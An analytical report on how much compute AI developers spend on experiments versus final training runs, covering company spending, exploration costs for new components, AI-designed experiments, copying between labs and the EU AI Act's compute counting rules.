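The share of OpenAI's research compute spending that goes to final training runs may have fallen since 2024. According to Epoch AI, press reports of the company's projections imply that this spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had still spent $480 million on final runs in 2025, their share would have dropped to about 5%. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI also released other models that year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for all computing in 2026, including serving users, at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 level.

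The available figures don't give a ratio of total development compute to final-run compute for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, but it has no estimate for final runs. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. The article doesn't split the amount between research and serving customers. Applying the 2025 proportions would be unwise, because revenue grew fourteenfold between those two half-years and serving customers probably took a larger share.

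R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion. That is more than the company's entire compute and infrastructure expense, so it presumably includes salaries and other costs. Calculating the ratio of total development compute to final-run compute would require knowing how much of the compute expense went to research and estimating what the final runs cost.

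### From spending to operations

Company ratios are in dollars. Final runs make up a larger share of total FLOP than of dollars or chip time, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Suppose a company spends $100 on research compute, $10 of it on final runs, and rents identical chips at $1 an hour. The final runs get 10 hours and the experiments get 90. If final runs use 30% of the chips' peak speed and experiments use 15%, the final runs do 10 × 0.30 = 3 units of work and the experiments do 90 × 0.15 = 13.5. Final runs then account for 3 of 16.5 units, or 18% of the FLOP, but only 10% of the spending. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the share is smaller in FLOP, which would be true only if experiments used chips more efficiently than final runs.

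The size of the correction is harder to estimate, because nobody has published the utilisation of a whole project's experiments. Olmo 3's power readings offer some evidence, though power is a poor guide to useful work. Development took 82.2% of GPU-hours and 80.9% of GPU energy, so GPUs drew only about 8% less power on average during development than during final training. However, chips generating answers for reinforcement learning drew about 600 watts, nearly as much as in pre-training, even though generating text usually achieves a much smaller share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed.

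The mix of stages gives another partial estimate. Reinforcement learning made up 19% of Olmo 3's development hours but 8% of its final-run hours. If reinforcement learning ran at 10% utilisation and everything else at 40%, average utilisation would be 34% for development and 38% for final runs, and r would rise from 17.8% to only about 19%. It would reach the 30% that follows from halved utilisation only if experiments were also much less efficient than final runs within each stage.

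The correction is probably larger for companies than for Olmo 3, because a cloud bill includes the hours when reserved chips sit idle between experiments, which a log of training jobs may leave out. Still, only an extreme correction would reverse the overall finding. For final runs to account for half of OpenAI's research FLOP in 2024, experiments would have had to run at about a tenth of the final runs' utilisation. For Olmo 3, they would have had to run at about a fifth.

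The last column below assumes that experiments ran at half the utilisation of the final runs. It is blank for ratios based on energy or emissions because the same formula can't convert them.

| Case | Unit | What the total covers | Ratio r | r in FLOP at half utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | GPU-hours | Pre-training of one model | 63% | 77% |
| OLMo models in the 2025 study | Energy | Several generations, mainly pre-training | 67% | |
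| The same, with unreleased models as development | Energy | Several generations, mainly pre-training | 60% | |
| Olmo 3, pre-training | GPU-hours | One stage, two model sizes | 31.5% | 48% |
| Olmo 3, all stages | GPU-hours | One model family, without synthetic data | 17.8% | 30% |
| Olmo 3, all stages | Operational emissions | One model family, with synthetic data as development | 15.9% | |
| Moshi | GPU-hours | One project, four modules | under 4% | about 7% |
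| OpenAI, 2024 | Dollars | A year of research compute | 9.6% | 18% |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | Dollars | A year of research compute | 22.6% | 37% |
| MiniMax, without Hailuo's final runs | Dollars | A year of research compute, including Hailuo's research | 12.2% | 22% |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | Dollars | A year of research compute bought from other companies | 12.3% | 22% |

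## Why a new component takes more experiments than a standard one

The compute that a project uses outside its final run depends on how many experiments the developers do and how large each one is. Suppose they run n trials of a given kind, and each trial uses a fraction ρ of the final run's compute. Adding up every kind of trial gives

development multiplier = 1 + Σ nρ

where the 1 is the final run itself.

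Two hypothetical components illustrate the formula. The first is a standard component, whose developers start from a tested recipe and adjust it in 100 trials that each use 0.5% as much compute as the final run. Development therefore uses half as much compute as the final run (100 × 0.005 = 0.5), so the multiplier is 1.5. Trials of about this size are realistic, since Hugging Face's ablations for SmolLM3 averaged at most 0.4% of the main run's compute.

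The second component is new. Its developers do the same 100 small trials, but they also need larger ones, and two full-size runs fail:

| Kind of trial | Number | Compute of each, relative to the final run | Total, in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Larger | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Failed at full size | 2 | 100% | 2 |

The multiplier is 1 + 8.5, or 9.5. Development takes 17 times as much compute as it did for the standard component, although the number of trials rises by only 32%. The rest of the increase comes from the size of the average trial, which is about 13 times as large. If the 32 extra trials had been small ones, the multiplier would have been 1.66.

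López-Rauhut and colleagues found a similar concentration in Moshi's logs, where 13% of the runs, excluding those for the language backbone, used 89% of the compute. To explain a multiplier like Moshi's, we therefore need to know both why new components need more trials and why so many of those trials are large.

### What adds trials

Someone training a standard language model can copy the learning rate and most other settings from a published recipe. For a new component, the copied values may be badly wrong. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, the procedures that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights. One setting the study tuned was weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Its best value was about 0.1 for AdamW, the usual optimizer, and about 0.6 for Lion, a fairly similar one.

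To find such values, Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, kept the best value, and went through the list again until nothing improved. They repeated this search for six combinations of model size and amount of data. They also had to tune AdamW, because a fair test of a new component includes trials of the old one. Correcting one setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a small model train up to twice as fast. Several new optimizers had supposedly doubled training speed, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW.

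Tuning doesn't always make a new design competitive with the standard one. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. They then tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best reached a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.265, worse than the standard model's 2.182.

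Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed for most of their comparisons. They argued that a useful change should work without delicate tuning, and that if poor settings were the problem, a few more of the changes should have worked by luck. The later work on optimizers weakens this argument, since wrong settings can hide a real gain. Whoever is right, a developer still has to budget for trials, because it takes some to show that a bad idea should be dropped and more to show that a good one works.

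The success rate has stayed low. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Only two changes clearly improved the model after a correction for the number of comparisons. They didn't tune the settings for each change, so they may have missed some good ones. But every change they tested had already looked promising enough to publish, whereas ideas for a component that nobody has built before haven't passed that filter.

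Developers need further trials to test how a new component interacts with the rest of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute each of several improvements saved on its own. Multiplying these savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older type of network, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Testing ten yes-or-no choices separately takes ten trials, testing every pair takes 45, and testing every combination takes 1,024. Developers who use a tested recipe can skip most of these trials because someone has already shown that its parts work together.

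In a project with several new components, changing one can also undo work on another. Moshi's main model learned to predict the tokens its tokenizer produced, so changing those tokens would have made the main model's earlier training partly obsolete. Any retraining would then count towards the main model's development compute, even though the change was in the tokenizer.

### What makes trials larger

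Developers of standard language models can do most of their testing on small models because loss falls predictably with size. The usual scaling law is

L(N) ∝ N^(−α)

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and α is a constant. Laboratories estimate α from a few runs and extrapolate to models that are orders of magnitude larger, as *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. In the cost model, a reliable scaling law keeps ρ small.

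The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one, so developers need a method for transferring settings between model sizes. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced one and explained it with sums of random numbers. The sum of n random numbers with an average of zero typically grows in proportion to √n, so a multiplier that brings a sum of 100 such numbers to the right size is ten times too large for a sum of 10,000. Writing the multiplier as α/√n makes the best α the same for both sums.

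Neural networks have a similar problem. When the team widened a simple network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, the best learning rate moved by about a factor of ten. Their method rescales each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that one update changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. Developers can then tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one. The team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the large model's pre-training, so it added 0.07 to the multiplier. For a model with 350 million parameters, tuning used about as much compute as one pre-training run, so it added 1. This kind of transfer saves a larger share of compute when the final run is larger.

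However, the method works only if developers rescale all the relevant settings correctly, and the paper warned that the tuned values might not carry over to different data or tasks. A new component may also need its own scaling rules. One example is Muon, an optimizer that updates whole matrices of weights together. Wen and colleagues found that the speedup from Muon and similar optimizers shrank from 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that poorly scaled settings caused this decline. They derived separate scaling rules for Muon and two related optimizers. All three then stayed close to a 1.4-fold speedup from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas without the rules the advantage disappeared quickly as the models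 grew.

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that one rule for scaling depth failed to preserve the best learning rate for a version of Muon. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a modified Muon that kept a 20 to 30% speedup at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for the earlier version. The modified version also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though with hand-chosen settings. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* cites these mixed results alongside a report that Muon needed only 52% of AdamW's compute. It raises the question of whether the new optimizer changes α or only reduces compute by a constant factor.

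The difference matters because, when the exponent changes, a small trial can favor the design that would do worse at full scale. Suppose the loss of an old design falls with compute C as C^(−0.05), and that of a new design as 1.1 × C^(−0.06). At C = 1 the new design's loss is 10% higher, and it becomes lower than the old design's only after compute has grown almost 14,000-fold. Developers have to test at several sizes to discover this. Trials at 1%, 3% and 10% of the final run's compute use 14% in total, compared with 1% for the smallest trial alone.

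Gundlach and colleagues found a real case of this kind in the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolated from models of at most 29 million parameters to estimate a gap of about 77-fold at the amounts of compute used in 2017. The smallest comparison would therefore have shown about a tenth of the Transformer's advantage at that scale.

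Gundlach and colleagues also looked at a correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The earlier rule was wrong partly because it came from experiments on small models. Together, the correction and the move to Transformers account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments partly because they need to test whether algorithms scale well.

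But many new ideas don't behave this way. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four post-2017 improvements from the Transformer, its scaling exponent hardly changed, so small trials would have given roughly the right answer for those four. Zhao and colleagues retested some of their changes at 3 billion parameters, and all nine that finished training still helped or hurt as before, although the promising ones ranked differently. This agrees with Hugging Face's experience that small trials are better at rejecting bad ideas than at confirming good ones.

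Three other changes failed at 3 billion parameters because training became unstable. One had been among only two clear improvements at 1.2 billion. Zhao and colleagues ran it three times from different random starting points, and each time training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The problem appeared only at the larger size, where a full run took about nine times as much chip time. Different settings might have prevented it, but finding them would have taken more runs at that size.

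López-Rauhut and colleagues argue that developers of speech models like Moshi had no equivalent of the scaling laws for language models and had to do more of their work at large scale. This fits the concentration of Moshi's compute in a few large runs. However, the logs don't record why Kyutai chose each run's size, so its caution or inexperience as a new laboratory could also have contributed.

### Telling whether a change worked

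Developers of a new component may not have a reliable way to judge their trials. Loss is the easiest measure to get because every training run produces it, but it falls very slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that if the scaling exponent is 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute (0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4). A small measurement error can therefore make a useless change look valuable, and developers have to repeat runs to rule out chance.

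Loss can also be the wrong measure. One change that Zhao and colleagues tested, Sigmoid Attention, raised loss by only 2.4% but cut the average score on 12 benchmarks from 48% to 32%. Another raised loss by 3% and lowered the score by six points. This mismatch occurred mainly in changes to attention, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different tokens. When changes elsewhere in the network failed, loss was a reasonable indicator of the failure. A developer who knows a component well can learn when this quick test is reliable, but a developer working with a new component lacks that knowledge too.

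Stopping trials early is risky. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers could change late in training, as the learning rate fell, so they compared optimizers only at the end of complete runs. Testing speech components can also require human listeners, as Kyutai found with its tokenizer.

### Two hard cases

Some new techniques need almost no training runs to develop, so novelty alone doesn't make development compute-intensive. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that nine of 36 innovations in pre-training used a negligible number of operations. They were ways of doing the same mathematics faster or with fewer resources. Developers don't have to train a model to check whether such a change harms quality, because the result is the same by construction. They only have to check that the code is correct and runs well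 on many chips, which takes a few training steps. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across chips, needed hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations per second but very little total compute.

FlashAttention is a more memory-efficient way to compute attention. Barnett estimates that the experiments in its original paper used 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 15 times the figure for the original Transformer paper. Barnett's estimates cover the compute researchers used in their published experiments, which can be more than the innovation required.

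By contrast, Olmo 3 had a fairly conventional architecture but a new data recipe, and its mid-training and data-mixing experiments had a multiplier of 40. The developers couldn't work out in advance how a new mixture of mathematics, code and other text would affect the model, so they had to train on it to find out. The final runs were also short, which raised the multiplier and made full-length trials practical.

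These cases suggest that the amount of exploration depends on how well developers can predict a result without a large run. A new architecture usually makes prediction harder, but new data for an old architecture can too. Original engineering, on the other hand, may create almost no uncertainty about the finished model. Predictability also makes novelty easier to define before anyone knows the multiplier, because developers can ask whether a tested recipe exists, whether its settings carry over between sizes, and whether a measurement that takes little compute agrees with the final goal.

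### When AI systems choose the experiments

An AI system that picks better experiments could reduce the exploration needed. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, with at least two on each problem.

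Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If a 2.3-fold saving applied to all development of the hypothetical new component, its trials would use as much compute as 3.7 final runs instead of 8.5, and the multiplier would fall from 9.5 to 4.7.

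The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because the test left out much of what makes new components take so much compute. Every problem fitted on one chip and came with a fast, reliable score. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score from two earlier models. Their efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert level for the better one. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant, but we would expect a drop without a trusted test. If AI made only the 100 small trials more efficient, not the large ones, the invented component's multiplier would fall only from 9.5 to 9.2.

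It is also unclear how well AI systems handle fundamentally new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no structural element that was absent from the literature. The human submissions had none either, so this doesn't show that people are better at invention. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for anyone to develop a new idea. The benchmark also doesn't measure the separate skill of choosing which ideas to test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

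AI could eventually make many trials unnecessary by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to use earlier attempts to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by late 2030. But these experiments are small, and to replace the trials that use the most compute, a model would have to predict results at a larger size.

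Developers might also pursue more questions if each takes less compute to answer. If AI cuts the compute needed per question by a factor e, and developers then pursue g times as many questions, development compute changes by a factor of g/e. If e is 2.3, development compute falls only if g is below 2.3. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly because of the expert's time. At those prices, a laboratory with enough chips could afford about 32 AI attempts for every human one. Extra runs can also bring no benefit. In one comparison, a single agent that both designed and coded its experiments did about three times as many training runs as the two-agent version in the same 40 hours, but did no better.

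Some of the compute would also move from training runs to the AI models' own reasoning. The 40-hour limit didn't include the compute used to run these models, which belongs in development compute when a project relies on them. At the assumed price of $2.50 an hour, 40 hours cost $100, so most of the $282 probably paid for running the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier version of Opus think more between experiments, its estimated efficiency rose by 38% and the total cost rose by 53%, although the efficiency gain could be due to chance.

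AI will probably reduce the compute needed to explore a single, well-defined component that can be scored reliably. But it seems more likely to increase the total for a whole laboratory, because easier attempts make it worthwhile to pursue ideas that would not have justified an expert's time.

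## Who pays for exploration when a design is reused or copied

A laboratory has to find out only once whether a design works. Suppose that takes E of exploration, and the laboratory then builds k models with the design, each with a final run of F. Dividing the exploration equally gives each model a total of

F + E/k

A follower who learns the result from someone else uses F + φE of compute, where φ is the fraction of the exploration that the follower has to repeat. Every model also needs its own tuning, which the example below ignores.

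Say exploration takes 90 units of compute and three models share it, each with a final run of 10. The laboratory uses 120 units altogether, and there are several ways to assign them:

| Method | First model | Second model | Third model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exploration goes to the first model | 100 | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| Equal split | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| All exploration goes to every model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

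The methods measure different things. Dropping the third model would have saved 10 units, but making it with no earlier work to draw on would have taken 100. Game theory offers a justification for the equal split through the Shapley value, which is the average amount a model adds to total compute across every order in which the laboratory could have built the three models. A model comes first in a third of the orders and adds 100 units. In the rest it adds 10, so the average is 40. However, a model's equal share keeps changing after release as more models reuse the design. The first model's share was 100 units when it came out, 55 after the second model and 40 after the third, though the model itself had not changed.

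The third model's ratio of final-run to total compute is therefore 100%, 25% or 10%, and no property of the model determines which. A follower that must repeat a fifth of the exploration uses 10 + 18 = 28 units, so its ratio is 36%.

Other systems already use the results of Moshi's exploration. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026) lists two that use its tokenizer, Kyutai's speech translation model Hibiki and a conversational agent from Sesame AI. Kyutai logged all the work under Moshi. The early experiments took about 93 GPU-years. If half of that were counted under Hibiki instead, Moshi's total would fall from 372 GPU-years to about 326 and its multiplier from 26 to 23. The change is small because most of Moshi's development compute went to later stages.

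### The research behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Much AI research is also used far outside the laboratory that paid for it. Barnett examined two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and three predecessors, and listed 36 pre-training innovations that their developers had used. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including ablations, and added up the results. Some figures came from the papers' authors. Barnett also recorded hardware capacity, the combined speed of the chips, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s).

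| Innovation | Year | Purpose | FLOP in published experiments | Hardware, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Basic architecture | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | Encodes where each token stands | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000 |
| PTD-P | 2021 | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 479,232 |
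| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Divides compute between model size and data | 1.1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Saves memory when generating text | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2,200 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Saves more of the same memory | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

For the 27 innovations that needed more than a negligible number of operations, the compute used in the experiments grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth.

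The compute figures for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of what DeepSeek-V3's own pre-training used. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations in V3, and its published experiments on them used 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Published experiments on the 12 it took from elsewhere used 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Others therefore supplied about half of the compute for the published research behind V3.

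Two of DeepSeek's five built on ideas that others had published, which gives a rough sense of φ. Its experiments with multi-token prediction used 45% as much compute as the earlier paper on the technique. For fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to complete a gap in a text, DeepSeek's validation used 32% more compute than the original research. Making sure that a published idea works in a new setting can evidently take a follower more compute than the original research took, at least in published experiments.

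These totals understate the compute used to make the discoveries. They leave out failed attempts, preliminary trials, the earlier research that an idea builds on, and later papers that confirm it at a larger scale. Someone applying Barnett's method to Kyutai's paper on Moshi would have counted only the final runs, the ablations and the safety analyses, which together took about 15% of the project's compute. If the same share applied to the 36 innovations, they would have used about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as V3's pre-training. That estimate is weak because it relies on one speech model from a new laboratory, but better evidence is hard to find.

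The same totals may overstate how much compute the discoveries required. The leading laboratories had plenty of compute and little reason to economise. With less compute, researchers would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

### What a cap on research compute would have blocked

Barnett used the list to estimate how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for experiments of this size.

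The age of the innovations weakens this conclusion. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed 18 of the 36 innovations, including the nine that needed almost no operations, but it would have blocked all eight from 2024. The finding that a hardware cap of eight chips would have allowed about half rests on older work, because Barnett could establish the hardware for only 23 innovations, none of them from 2024.

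Barnett recognises the trend. If it continued to 2028, the median innovation that needs training runs would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware would equal about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might slow progress and would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

How much a cap slows research also depends on whether it limits operations or chips. Barnett suggests, as an example, a budget of 10²¹ FLOP that renews every month. DeepSeek's experiments on balancing the load between parts of a model would have used three months of that budget, and the original experiments on multi-token prediction would have used 32 years of it. With a limit on chips, researchers can wait longer for their experiments to finish. Eight H100s running at 35% of their peak speed would need about two years to repeat DeepSeek's own work on multi-token prediction, assuming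 it fit on them.

Some innovations would also have been harder to recognise under a compute cap. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers under a tight cap could run the small experiment, see a gain of only 10% and abandon the design. However, the original experiments on the Transformer, whose advantage also grows with scale, would have fitted under every cap discussed here.

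### How results reach other developers

A follower that reuses somebody else's finished weights, and not just a published idea, avoids most of the final run as well as the exploration. Ohashi, Iizuka and colleagues did this with Moshi in *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025). They kept the tokenizer, replaced the English text vocabulary with a Japanese one and continued training on about 60,000 hours of Japanese speech. The main run took 36 hours on 128 V100 chips, and fine-tuning took two hours on 16. That is 4,640 GPU-hours, or about half a GPU-year. Moshi's main model took 223 GPU-years, over 400 times as many, on much faster chips.

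Listeners gave the Japanese model 2.67 out of 5 for naturalness and 2.19 for meaningfulness. An older design trained from scratch on Japanese data scored lower (2.44 and 1.76), but real recordings scored about 4.5 on both. Recordings encoded and then decoded by Moshi's tokenizer scored about 3.9, and Ohashi and colleagues concluded that the tokenizer, too, will need adapting to Japanese. They may therefore have only postponed some of the exploration they skipped. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) describes a Hindi system built the same way, which replaced the text vocabulary but kept Moshi's audio tokenizer unchanged and reused nearly all of its other weights.

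Developers who keep their weights private can still lose part of their advantage if others train on their models' outputs. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller Qwen models from Alibaba by training them on about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 3,700 times as many tokens. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter copy 72.6% and the smallest copy, with 1.5 billion parameters, 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow one.

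The method has limits. Copies often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge, and a company can withhold its best model from the public. Epoch AI also expects followers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning, because models seem to learn to reason across many kinds of task partly through their own trial and error.

Knowing that something is possible is sometimes enough to help others reproduce it. When Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made its breakthrough in predicting protein shapes, outsiders knew only the broad outline of its architecture. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute. Similarly, several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing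 the first, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. These estimates exclude any compute the followers used to work out the method.

Results also spread when researchers gossip or change jobs. The largest companies benefit from this too, since they read the same papers and hire from smaller rivals. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A follower also has to train its own model after learning the result, and if that takes three months, the leader has three more months to get ahead.

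### Do followers explore less?

If results spread this easily, companies behind the frontier should be able to skip many experiments and use a larger share of their compute for final runs. Denain and Wu compared this prediction, the catch-up hypothesis, with their estimates from company accounts. MiniMax fits, with a ratio of 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai, at 12.3%, doesn't clearly fit, even though one of its later models often identifies itself as Claude. That model may only have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

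Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter, especially with such wide error bars. MiniMax's fit also depends on the uncertain estimate for its video model.

The test has another problem, which adding more companies wouldn't solve. A low ratio can come from a small final run, as with Moshi's components. In the example above, a follower that repeated a fifth of the exploration had a ratio of 36%. If that follower also made its final run a fifth as large, its ratio would be 2 ÷ (2 + 18), or 10%, the same as for a leader that built one model. The ratio wouldn't show that the follower had skipped 80% of the exploration.

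Dollar amounts suggest that something like this happened:

| Company | Final runs | All other research compute | Final runs, relative to OpenAI | Other research compute, relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $480 million | $4.5 billion | 100% | 100% |
| MiniMax | $32 million | $109 million | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Z.ai | $27 million | $189 million | 5.5% | 4.2% |

The two Chinese companies spent far less than OpenAI on both experiments and final runs. The catch-up hypothesis, as Denain and Wu test it, requires the gap in experiment spending to be clearly larger than the gap in final-run spending. A better test would compare what two companies spent on exploration to reach the same abilities, but nobody has published those figures.

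A company's aims could also affect its ratio. A follower that only wants to catch up can rely on known methods, while one that hopes to overtake the leader has to look for new ones. DeepSeek had much less compute than the American leaders but still developed multi-head latent attention. Epoch AI notes that small laboratories may even take more risks with unproven algorithms, because a failed training run costs them less.

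### What copying means for compute-based rules

A successful copy can have the same final-run compute and abilities as the original but take far less total compute to develop. Suppose a law applied to models that took more than 50 units of total compute. It would cover the laboratory's first model, which took 100 units, but not the follower's copy, which took 28. A law based on the final run would treat the two alike, since each final run used 10 units. A rule that counts all development would also need a method for dividing shared exploration between models, because the total for the laboratory's second model could be 10, 40 or 100 units depending on the method.

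But exploration can also shrink the final run. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later, provided they knew the improved methods. Leading developers benefit too. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

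## What compute-based laws count and what they leave out

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer has to count more than the final run but much less than the whole project. The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

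A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable than its compute would indicate, but it can't rely on safeguards it has added. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### The EU count

The Act says little about what to count. Recital 111, in the preamble, refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The details are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), where the general rule is to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". On its own, this rule would cover most exploration, since developers explore to build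 a better model, but a list of exclusions narrows it considerably.

The EU count includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is public. It also includes discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. If the generator is as large as the model in training and the developer keeps one sample in ten, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, compared with six for training on it. The EU count should treat such text the same way as the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, whereas the Olmo 3 figures treat the two differently.

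If a model starts from existing weights or merges several sets, the developer also has to count the compute used to train those weights. Olmo 3's two parallel mid-training runs would both count, because the team merged the results. The guidelines make no exception for weights that came from another developer.

Developers may leave out the compute they use for:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
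- evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other purely diagnostic work
- work that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique, or failed experiments with synthetic data
- training a parent model, whose outputs then teach the new model through distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
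- recalculating intermediate results to save memory

The EU rule is therefore better described as counting compute whose results reach the released weights, either directly or through private training data, than as counting only the final run. The count includes the compute used to generate that data and earlier runs whose weights survive in the released model. Published training costs often omit those earlier runs. The count excludes operations that developers repeat in the final run to save memory. They often repeat the first half of each training step, which can raise the number of operations from six to eight per parameter for every token, and the extra two don't count.

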